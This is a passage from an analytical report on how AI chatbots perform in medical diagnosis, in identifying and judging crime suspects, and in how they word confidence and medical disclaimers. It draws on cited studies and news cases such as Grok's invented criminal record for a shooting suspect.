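*Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel, 2026) tested Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on photographs and short histories of 15 children with rashes. Three paediatricians rated the replies for usefulness and safety, and 82% of their ratings were in the top two of five categories, with no significant difference between the models. Yet in 9 of the 15 cases at least one model missed the diagnosis, and all three missed porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. A reply can give sensible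 advice but name the wrong cause. Each model answered each case only once, and the raters knew the right diagnoses.

Heacock wrote that, for now, non-generative methods did better than generative ones in medical imaging. Regulators generally treat this non-generative software as a medical device, and much of it looks for a single finding, such as bleeding in a brain CT scan. It gives the scan a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed threshold. Developers can test it on thousands of scans with known results and publish its error rates. Suppose it detects 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 5% of scans without one. Among 1,000 scans, 100 of them with bleeds, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so a doctor knows that about two alarms in three are real. Users can ask a chatbot anything, so a doctor can't infer from its error rate on one kind of question how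 often it will be right on another.

Lotfinia's study gives some support to Heacock's view. Its RAD-DINO classifiers, one for each finding, had the highest accuracy on questions about whether a finding was present, although they are a research baseline and not a medical product. But when the researchers replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, the classifiers still reported that the finding was present in 84% of cases, while Gemma usually replied that it couldn't answer because there was no chest. Someone therefore has to check that software built for one finding receives the right kind of image.

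## Naming, judging and diagnosing a suspect

After a serious crime, people ask chatbots at least four kinds of question about a suspect: what is on record about him, who the person in a picture is, whether he did it, and whether he is mentally ill. A model can answer all four in equally confident sentences, but each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
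| What does the record say about him? | Court files, charge sheets, criminal history checks | Anyone with access to the files |
| Who is the person in this picture? | An unaltered picture that shows enough of the face, a confirmed picture to compare it with, and other evidence that he was there | Investigators |
| Did he do it? | The evidence for and against, after both sides have had a chance to test it | A court |
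| Is he mentally ill? | An examination, his medical history, and accounts from people who know him | A clinician who has examined him |

Only the first question is always a lookup. The second becomes one if officials publish a name with the picture. Answering one question doesn't answer the next, since a man with a long criminal record or a mental illness may be innocent of this crime.

### A criminal record that nobody could find

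On 29 June 2025 a gunman killed two firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, and injured a third. Police found the suspect, 20-year-old Wess Roley, dead at the scene. The next day an X user posted screenshots of a reply from Grok about Roley's past. It listed a 2024 arrest for attacking a woman with a knife, a felony charge, a guilty plea to misdemeanour assault, and a no-contact order that followed threats against his family. One post repeating these claims got 1.8 million views.

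Tuquero (2025), in *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, checked the claims with the authorities. The local sheriff's office ran a national criminal history check and found nothing. It knew Roley only from five minor contacts over trespassing and welfare checks, and said nobody had issued a no-contact order in the county. Prosecutors and the court clerk in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes his former home of Phoenix, had no cases against him. One officer noted that judges sometimes seal juvenile records, but Roley was at least 18 throughout 2024, so a sealed juvenile record can't explain an arrest that year.

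This was a failed lookup. The question had a definite answer, and officials found it by searching their records. Grok had no such record and produced text that looked like one. The plea to a lesser charge probably made the story more convincing, because readers expect that sort of detail in a court file.

### Naming a suspect before officials do

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok identified the wrong man as the suspect before officials released a name. Grok eventually posted a correction, but the man's name and face were already circulating on X.

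Unlike Roley's criminal history, the suspect's name was not yet on public record. The useful answer was that officials hadn't named anyone, and a model with web search could have checked that. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above some search results, made a similar error. When someone searched for the last person to ask Kirk a question, the summary said that this man was the FBI's person of interest. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. Early reports may well have mentioned the man close to the FBI's search, and a summary can wrongly combine separate facts from the same page.

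Grok also got recorded facts wrong. CBS News found a dozen replies from the day after Kirk's death in which Grok described him as alive. After Utah's governor named Tyler Robinson as the suspect in custody, one Grok post called Robinson a registered Republican, while others called him nonpartisan. Voter records show no party affiliation.

These examples show that a correction can come too late to help a person a chatbot has accused, but they don't give an error rate.

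### Enhanced and unmasked faces

The day after Kirk's death, the FBI released security camera pictures of a person of interest, and X users asked Grok to enhance them. A generative model can't recover detail the camera didn't capture, so it fills the gaps with detail that is likely given the rest of the picture and the model's training data. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes the results as pictures of a different person. Grok changed the shape of the man's sunglasses and replaced the flag on his shirt with a white patch of random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, Grok made the man look like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

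The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of these pictures, which had a Grok watermark, and told its followers that the image was much clearer than others in the media. The office later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

The altered pictures also led some social media users to suspect that officials had the wrong man, because the chin and nose differed from those in Robinson's mugshot. An invented face can therefore direct suspicion at an innocent person or away from the person the real evidence concerns.

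In Minneapolis in 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good. He was wearing a mask in the eyewitness videos, so X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. Within hours, a picture of a man without a mask, apparently made by Grok, was circulating. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that an enhanced face can look clear and still be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

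The mask hid the nose, mouth and chin, and many different ones are compatible with the part of the face above it. This is data uncertainty, so a better model couldn't have solved the problem.

A false name spread alongside the picture; news organisations later identified the agent as someone else. At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, and another was a gun shop owner in Missouri who woke to find his Facebook page under attack. NPR reported that the origin of the name was not immediately clear, so there is no basis for blaming Grok for it.

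### A hundred false matches for one culprit

Even a genuine photograph and an accurate face-matching program can point to the wrong person. Suppose a culprit is one of a million people whose photographs are in a database. The program always recognises him, but it also matches one innocent person in every 10,000. The expected number of false matches is

999,999 × 1/10,000 ≈ 100

The program therefore returns about 101 names, and only one is the culprit's. A person on the list has about a 1% chance of being the culprit, even though the program correctly rules out 99.99% of innocent people. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999 and the likelihood ratio is 10,000, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 100.

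The same match would be almost conclusive if police already knew that the culprit was one of ten people in a locked building. The prior odds would then be 1 to 9 and the posterior odds 10,000 to 9, a probability of more than 99.9%.

Investigators can also narrow a long list with other evidence. If the culprit's phone was certainly near the scene, but only one innocent person in 100 had a phone there, a matched person whose phone was there has about a 50% chance of being the culprit. Another check of the same strength would raise that to 99%. But the checks must be independent. A second face-matching program would probably pick out many of the same lookalikes, and a thousand X accounts repeating a name add very little if they all got it from one post.

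A chatbot that names someone from a picture usually gives no list of other matches and no error rate, so the user can't tell whether that person was one of ten candidates or one of a million.

### Verdicts in mock trials

A model's judgement of guilt is hard to test because the truth about a real crime may remain in dispute, and an invented case may have no true answer. Researchers therefore usually compare models' verdicts with those of people who read the same material.

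In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial from an earlier experiment with human volunteers. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or white), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in total.

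Several of the same researchers also wrote *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025). It uses a case in which a masked man fires a shot into the floor during an attempted robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant's car and find a 9-mm handgun, and a firearms examiner compares it with the bullet. The researchers used seven versions of the examiner's conclusion, with and without cross-examination, and collected 5,600 responses from GPT-4o. The models in both studies are now old.

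| Case | Guilty verdicts: models | Guilty verdicts: people | Average probability: models | Average probability: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault | 21% | 49% | 64% | 59% |
| Robbery, examiner's result inconclusive | 0% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Robbery, gun "cannot be excluded" | 0.3% | 39% | 51% | 59% |
| Robbery, examiner identifies the gun | 12% | 61% | 62% | 69% |

The probability in the robbery case is the chance that the defendant fired the gun. In both studies, the models gave probabilities fairly close to people's but convicted much less often. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof.

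People may also have convicted more often than the models because their ratings varied more. The standard deviation was 22 to 32 points for the human volunteers and 2.7 for Claude, so more of the people's ratings could have passed a high threshold. But a rough calculation suggests that the standards differed too. People's ratings averaged 59% and about half of them convicted, which implies a threshold of around 60% if they all used the same one. The models convicted 21% of the time, which implies a threshold of about 74% if their ratings followed a bell curve. Both thresholds are low for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

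The number of accusers had by far the largest effect on the models' verdicts. Sun and colleagues report that defendants with five accusers were 18 times more likely to be found guilty than those with one, but 18 is an odds ratio. Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, it implies conviction rates of roughly 3% with one accuser and 39% with five, a little more than a tenfold rise. Sun and colleagues treat this as a bias that models share with people. However, five people independently describing similar assaults is evidence, even though courts often restrict its use.

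The defendant's race and status are harder to justify as reasons for a verdict. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, and the human volunteers were biased in the same direction. The odds were also 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. But when o1-preview was given the two versions side by side, it rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. Asking a model to compare two defendants may therefore not show how it judges each one separately.

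The probabilities in the robbery case are questionable even where the verdicts seem sensible. When the examiner's result was inconclusive, the evidence against the defendant was little more than his possession of a common type of handgun two days later. GPT-4o still gave a 40% chance that he had fired the shot, and people gave 38%. If 1,000 people in the area owned such a gun and nothing else distinguished him, the chance that he had fired the shot would be 0.1%.

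Identifying the gun would raise that figure, but perhaps not by much. In a 2016 report, US presidential science advisers warned that firearms examiners might wrongly declare a match in as many as 1 in 46 cases. At that rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 46 and raises 0.1% to about 4%, still far below GPT-4o's 62%. The number of gun owners is invented, and the examiners' true error rate may be lower, but the gap between this estimate and the ratings is large. Both people and GPT-4o may have assumed that police had some other reason to suspect him, although jurors are supposed to decide on the evidence in court.

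GPT-4o became more cautious about firearms matches when given material from the 2016 report. The prompt also described it as an "expert juror", so the report may not account for the whole change.

Mock trials of this kind also leave out much of a jury's work. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors on controversial criminal cases and found that their first impressions tended to persist and that a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt him. It did not simulate jury deliberation. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, conclude that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini can't faithfully reproduce jurors' reasoning. That failure matters to a lawyer rehearsing a case, but it doesn't show whether models or jurors reach better verdicts.

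### Comparing models with judges

Judges also have to decide how much weight to give rules, precedents and the circumstances of a case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Students in the earlier experiment had responded much like GPT-4o.

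Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, also included laypeople, lawyers and judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two. Whoever writes such a model's instructions therefore makes part of the judgement, perhaps without realising it.

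The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports the same pattern for 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts apply in many areas of law, although the models tracked people's answers fairly well on average.

This clustering makes some comparisons with judges look more favourable to models than they are. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. It used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study suggests that models can sentence more accurately.

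Suppose five judges choose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always gives 9.5 differs from it by only 1.5 years, so it scores better than the judges by repeating one number. If the judges' errors tend to cancel out, their average may be better than most individual sentences, so being close to it has some value. But closeness to the average won't reveal a mistake that most judges share. A consistent answer also hides how far judges disagree, as it does with the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used.

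A Polish exam allows a more direct comparison between knowledge of the law and the ability to apply it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but scored below 40% for legal reasoning. The two scores measure different things, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the gap. The examiners' comments also suggest a gap. They described one model's work as something that "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

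Courts also hear arguments from both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a good judge should be open to persuasion but shouldn't simply side with the more skilful advocate. They took 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, had more and less convincing models argue each side, and measured how much the advocates' quality affected another model's decision. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a suspect is guilty often gives it only one side of the case.

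### Why psychiatrists do not diagnose strangers in public

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. It published many of their opinions, and Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the *Goldwater rule*, which makes it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined that person and have proper authorisation to speak. They may still explain a condition in general terms.

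The rule exists partly because a suspect's posts and photographs show only some of his behaviour, and he may have chosen them to create an impression. Mania, drug use and some brain diseases can look alike in a short video. An examination lets a psychiatrist ask when the symptoms began and look for other causes. The rule also protects people from having a diagnosis made public without their consent. Critics object that long-term public behaviour is sometimes better evidence than an interview, in which a patient can lie. The rule binds the association's members, not chatbots or their users, but a model that sees only the same posts also lacks the evidence an examination would provide.

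Psychiatrists who work for courts sometimes have to give an opinion on someone they haven't examined, for instance because the person has died or refuses to take part. Professional guidance requires them to disclose this limitation and to separate verified from unverified information, according to Hudon's *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (August 2026). A chatbot could follow the same practice by naming its sources, pointing out that nobody has examined the suspect, and not offering a diagnosis.

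Even a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a suspect is legally responsible, because that depends on the law and on his state of mind at the time of the crime, possibly months before any examination.

### Psychiatric diagnosis from written cases

*AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, that tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 93 written cases from a psychiatry casebook. In one condition, the models read a case and gave the most likely diagnoses. In the other, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, and a decision tree written by experts turned the answers into a diagnosis.

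When asked directly, GPT-4o found the casebook's diagnosis in about 77% of cases, but only about 40% of the diagnoses the models gave were correct. With the decision trees, these figures were 71% and 65%. If each case had one correct diagnosis, the trees reduced incorrect diagnoses by about two-thirds, from about 115 to 38 per 100 cases, and correct ones from about 77 to 71.

The direct prompt may have encouraged some of the overdiagnosis by asking for more than one possibility. A member of the public may read the resulting list as conditions the suspect has. Everyone in the casebook had a disorder, so the study can't show how often the models would diagnose someone who was well. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, expects the models to do worse with real patients.

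In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (2026), Fong, Carollo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 on 46 psychiatric cases, presented as either a narrative or an outline, with three prompts. Two clinical psychologists rated how close each diagnosis was to the reference diagnosis. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.08 higher than GPT-3.5's on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did well with every prompt and format. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when told to act as a clinical psychologist than when simply asked for a diagnosis and a justification.

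Even GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.79, so many of the cases were probably not very difficult. The two studies are also compatible, since a model can be good at naming the diagnosis that best fits a case and still add several wrong ones when asked for a list. Fong and colleagues caution that they measured agreement with a reference label, not the quality of a full clinical assessment. Psychiatrists often disagree about the same patient, and a review of 93 studies found only moderate agreement overall.

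Both studies gave the models case descriptions that someone had written with a diagnosis in mind. The writer had already decided which symptoms to include and which statements to believe. In a criminal case, those decisions are a large part of making the diagnosis, because a suspect may exaggerate symptoms to avoid prison or hide them to avoid hospital.

### Court reports and forecasts of violence

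Hudon would let models help with tasks that a psychiatrist can check against the file, such as transcribing interviews, indexing documents and putting events in order. He finds too little evidence to support using them to assess credibility or form the final opinion. This division resembles the one between lookup and judgement, but summarising involves both, since it requires deciding what to leave out.

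Omissions are also hard to notice. A psychiatrist can catch an invented arrest by searching the file for it, but she may have to reread the whole file to discover that a summary has left out a witness who contradicts the suspect. Hudon cites research in which GPT-4 invented something in about 42% of clinical summaries and left out at least one relevant item in 47%. Newer models invent less but still leave out relevant information.

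Courts may also ask whether someone is likely to be violent in future. Abreu Filho (2026), in *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis*, warns of a "prevalence trap" when the outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people will commit serious violence, and a model flags 18 of them along with 196 (20%) of the other 980. Only 18 of the 214 people flagged, about 8%, would commit serious violence.

Whether such a model is useful depends on what happens to the people it flags. Abreu Filho proposes using decision curve analysis, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of correct ones:

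net benefit = (correct alarms / people assessed) − (false alarms / people assessed) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the decision threshold. If being flagged leads only to an offer of support, a threshold of 5% might be reasonable, and the net benefit is 0.018 − 0.196 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.008. Finding 8 of the 20 violent people with no false alarms would have the same net benefit. If being flagged leads to detention and the threshold is 50%, the net benefit is 0.018 − 0.196 = −0.178, which is much worse than flagging nobody. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases. EU law forbids some predictions of criminal behaviour based solely on profiling, but a court or hospital that may lawfully use a forecast still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, given what happens to the people it flags.

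## How models word their certainty and how readers take it

A decision threshold is useful only to someone who knows roughly how likely the claim is. A court can ask for a forecasting tool's error rates, but a chatbot user usually has to judge the likelihood from the answer's wording alone.

The breathless woman with a recent knee replacement and a swollen calf had a 40% chance of a clot in her lungs. The table gives three ways a chatbot could word its answer if she asked whether she had one.

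| Form | Answer | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "There is about a 40% chance that you have a clot in your lungs." | Compare it with a threshold. 40% is easily enough to justify a scan. |
| Hedge tied to a particular doubt | "This may be a clot, but a calf can also swell because of the knee surgery itself. A scan would settle it." | Ask for the scan, and tell the doctor when the swelling began. |
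| General disclaimer | "You have a clot in your lungs. I am an AI, not a doctor, and this is not medical advice." | Very little. |

A probability doesn't help a reader asking about her potassium level if she doesn't know how high a probability is high enough, and it doesn't show her what would raise or lower it. A specific hedge does, but "may" could mean 5% or 80%. A general disclaimer would be just as true if her potassium were below the normal range, so it gives her no reason to doubt this claim more than any other. A good answer would combine the probability with the specific hedge and tell her to get medical help today. Researchers sometimes count that advice as a disclaimer and sometimes don't.

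### Nearly the same confidence in right and wrong answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested whether 12 models state higher probabilities for right answers than for wrong ones. The test used 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five medical specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. Two doctors checked a fifth of them and found no change in clinical meaning. For each question, the models had to divide 100% confidence among four options.

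The models' confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table shows six of the models, with all figures as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 58.6 | 56.5 |
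| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 74.4 | 76.4 |

The study's abstract gives the gap for individual models as 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but the detailed results vary slightly more. Llama-3-70B had a gap of 5.9 points, and four of the 12 models were a little more confident when they were wrong.

Even GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points is of little practical use. If a doctor saw one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o and trusted the one with the higher confidence, she would pick the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate is based on how widely GPT-4o's ratings varied and assumes they follow a bell curve. Qwen2-72B's ratings barely differed between right and wrong answers, so a doctor couldn't have used them to decide which answers to check. It still looks excellent by another measure, because its average confidence of 57.7% almost equals its accuracy.

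Weaker models also tended to be more confident (a correlation of −0.40), so confidence was a misleading way to choose between models. Someone who asked GPT-4o and Gemini the same question and believed the more confident one would usually have followed Gemini, the less accurate of the two.

A small gap between a model's stated confidence when it is right and when it is wrong isn't always a fault. If every X-ray in a test indicates a 70% chance of pneumonia, even a perfect forecaster will say 70% each time, whether the diagnosis turns out right or wrong. This explanation is weak for exam questions, because their writers intend each one to have a single defensible answer. Most of the uncertainty there comes from the model rather than the question, and the confidence ratings hardly reflected it.

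All 12 models are old. Models were also overconfident when they answered patients' questions about radiology reports, rating their confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for nearly all their worst errors. But GPT-4.1's stated confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were correct on factual questions with a single right answer, so models evidently differ a great deal.

### What "fairly certain" is worth

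Chatbots seldom give a percentage unless asked, and instead write "likely", "possibly" or "I'm fairly certain". These phrases would still be useful if each one always corresponded to about the same accuracy, because users could learn how often a particular model is right when it uses each phrase.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested five open models and two from OpenAI for that consistency. They prompted the models to express their confidence in words, then scored each phrase by the percentage of answers containing it that were right. If a model wrote "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them were right, the phrase would score 80%. The seven datasets included school maths, medical exam questions and legal cases.

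When Liu and colleagues worked out these values on some questions and applied them to others from the same dataset, the average error was 8.2 percentage points. It rose to 17.7 when they applied the values to a different dataset. Asking the models for a number instead of a phrase gave an average error of 16.6. GPT-4o was close to average within a dataset, with an error of 8.6 points, but did better than most across datasets (11.8) and with numbers (7.6). A user who had learned how often "fairly certain" answers are correct on maths problems would therefore often misjudge them on medical ones.

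The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets. Answers with "almost certain" could be right more often than answers with "probably" in one dataset and less often in the next. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. Rare phrases, whose measured accuracy is partly chance, don't explain this, because the correlation was just as low when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that a model had used at least 100 times.

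The phrases did track the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Fairly certain" seems to have mostly meant "about as reliable as this model usually is on such questions".

Liu and colleagues also fault the models for almost never using phrases that corresponded to less than 10% accuracy. This criticism is less convincing because some of the datasets consist of yes-or-no questions. A guess on these is right half the time, and a model that thought its answer only 10% likely should give the opposite answer. Such low values are possible only on questions with many possible answers.

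Newer models' wording can be even less informative when they aren't prompted to express confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They used the program to score models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one.

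| Model | Usual wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's usual wording didn't indicate whether its answers were right, but the percentages it gave for its confidence were fairly informative. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were useless, but its wording became a good guide when it was instructed to hedge. A user who sees percentages from one assistant and words like "probably" from another has no way of knowing which to take seriously.

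Tao and colleagues infer that models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it. This inference fits Claude much better than GPT-5, at least in this test. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's hedges improved when it reasoned for longer before answering. The scores also treat a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the better results may come from refusals rather than better-worded hedges.

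SimpleQA contains only lookups, and Liu's datasets all have answer keys, so neither study can show whether models hedge more on judgement calls. Readers could tell a judgement from a fact by its wording only if models did hedge more on judgements.

### Counting disclaimers

General disclaimers are easier to count than hedges, and they have become much rarer. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025. In early 2025 they gave the models 500 common health questions and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, three times each. They counted statements such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but not advice to see a doctor.

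Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 model's answers to the written questions, 12.4% of answers from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. In answers about images, the rate fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in either type of answer.

Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the yearly figures are less reliable than they look. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its written answers, probably accounts for most of the 2024 average. The 1.05% for images doesn't fit the results for individual models, since Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Counting the four 2025 models equally would give about 10%. Even that is half the 2023 rate, and nearly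 all of the disclaimers come from Google.

Sharma and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on images gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They warn that users may overestimate the newer models. Because the correlation compares different models, it doesn't show that any one model left disclaimers off the answers it was most likely to get right.

The disclaimers that did appear seem to have depended largely on the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 13.7% of those on emergencies and 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. This pattern only partly matches a split between judgement calls and lookups. Many drug interactions are on record and mental health questions often have no settled answer, but emergencies also call for judgement and got few disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may have treated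 mental health as a sensitive topic. For images, the models gave more disclaimers when the disease was serious. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of all mammograms.

Other researchers found warnings in most answers from the same period. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each for an audit published in *BMJ Open*. Gemini included a caveat or disclaimer recommending a medical expert in 44 of its 50 answers, DeepSeek in 38, Grok in 37, Meta AI in 32 and ChatGPT in 28, according to *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026). That is 179 of 250 answers, or 72%.

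Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. An even higher share of the 908 answers, 97%, advised seeing a medical professional.

| Study | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | A statement that the model is not a doctor or can't replace one | 0.97% |
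| *BMJ Open* audit | A caveat or disclaimer recommending a medical expert | 72% |
| Reis and colleagues | Any advice to see a professional, even if only "if it gets worse" | 97% |

The studies used different questions and models, but their definitions of a disclaimer probably explain most of the spread in their results. By 2025 chatbots had largely stopped describing themselves as unqualified but still told people to see doctors. The definition may also explain why BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the press release for the audit, mentions "few caveats or disclaimers" even though nearly three quarters of the answers had one.

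Answers in the audit could include a caveat and still be problematic. The researchers rated 124 of the 250 answers as problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. Since 179 of the 250 answers had caveats, at least 53 of the problematic ones must have had one. Grok gave highly problematic answers more often than chance would predict, yet it included more caveats than Meta AI or ChatGPT.

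The audit probably overstates how often ordinary users get bad answers, because it used questions designed to elicit misinformation. It also tested model versions that were already old at the time. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they included GPT-3.5 and Grok 2.

### A warning on every answer

A warning helps a reader judge an answer only if it is more common on doubtful answers than on sound ones. If it is equally common on both, whether it appears on every answer or on 1% of them, the reader should be exactly as confident as before. Bringing back the disclaimers of 2022 would therefore do little to help readers tell facts from judgement calls unless models put them mainly on the judgement calls.

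Reis and colleagues found that the difference can be large. A doctor and a psychologist had sorted the 227 questions by urgency. They judged that online advice was enough to begin with in 77 cases and that the patient needed a professional assessment in the other 150. Four models answered each question, giving 308 answers in the first group and 600 in the second.

At most 30 answers did not advise seeing a professional. Even if all 30 were in the low-urgency group, 90% of that group's answers still gave this advice, so its likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. A patient who gets this advice therefore learns almost nothing from it about whether her symptoms need a doctor.

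Advice to seek help *urgently* was far more selective. It appeared in 15 of the 308 low-urgency answers (5%) and 198 of the other 600 (33%), a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. A patient from this sample had a 66% chance of needing a professional, which rose to 93% if the answer told her to go urgently.

GPT-4o gave urgent advice only 23 times, twice in low-urgency cases, so at least 19 of the 40 patients with the most urgent symptoms didn't get it, though it told nearly all of them to see a doctor. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o graded all the answers in the study, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial.

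A disclaimer on every answer might still help by reminding people that no doctor has checked it. Reis and colleagues cite mixed evidence. One study found that disclaimers may have little effect on what users think or do, while in another, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Research also shows that people are more critical of medical advice labelled as coming from AI than of identical advice from a human expert. Such a label lowers trust in good and bad advice alike, which protects patients from a wrong diagnosis but may also discourage them from following a correct instruction to go to hospital.

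Hedges on settled questions do more direct harm. The *BMJ Open* audit, whose questions included "Does 5G cause cancer?", marked answers down for false balance, which includes hedging that puts scientific and unscientific claims on the same level. Answering that there are arguments on both sides sounds careful but misrepresents the evidence. If a chatbot uses the same cautious phrases for 5G and for an unclear scan, readers may conclude that the 5G question is open or that the caution about the scan is just routine.

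Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is, how much harm could follow and how easily a user might misunderstand. Only the adaptation could inform readers, and it would be more informative if it also depended on how far the evidence settles the answer. A mistake about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol could be fatal, but the dose is on record, so the useful addition is a source. A vague ache may be less serious but much harder to explain.

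### How readers turn words into numbers

A hedge has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the developer who tested it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to assign probabilities to 14 phrases, from "almost certain" to "very unlikely". Participants read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimated how probable Sonia thought rain was. The statements were about things no reader could check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, so that participants' own opinions wouldn't affect their estimates.

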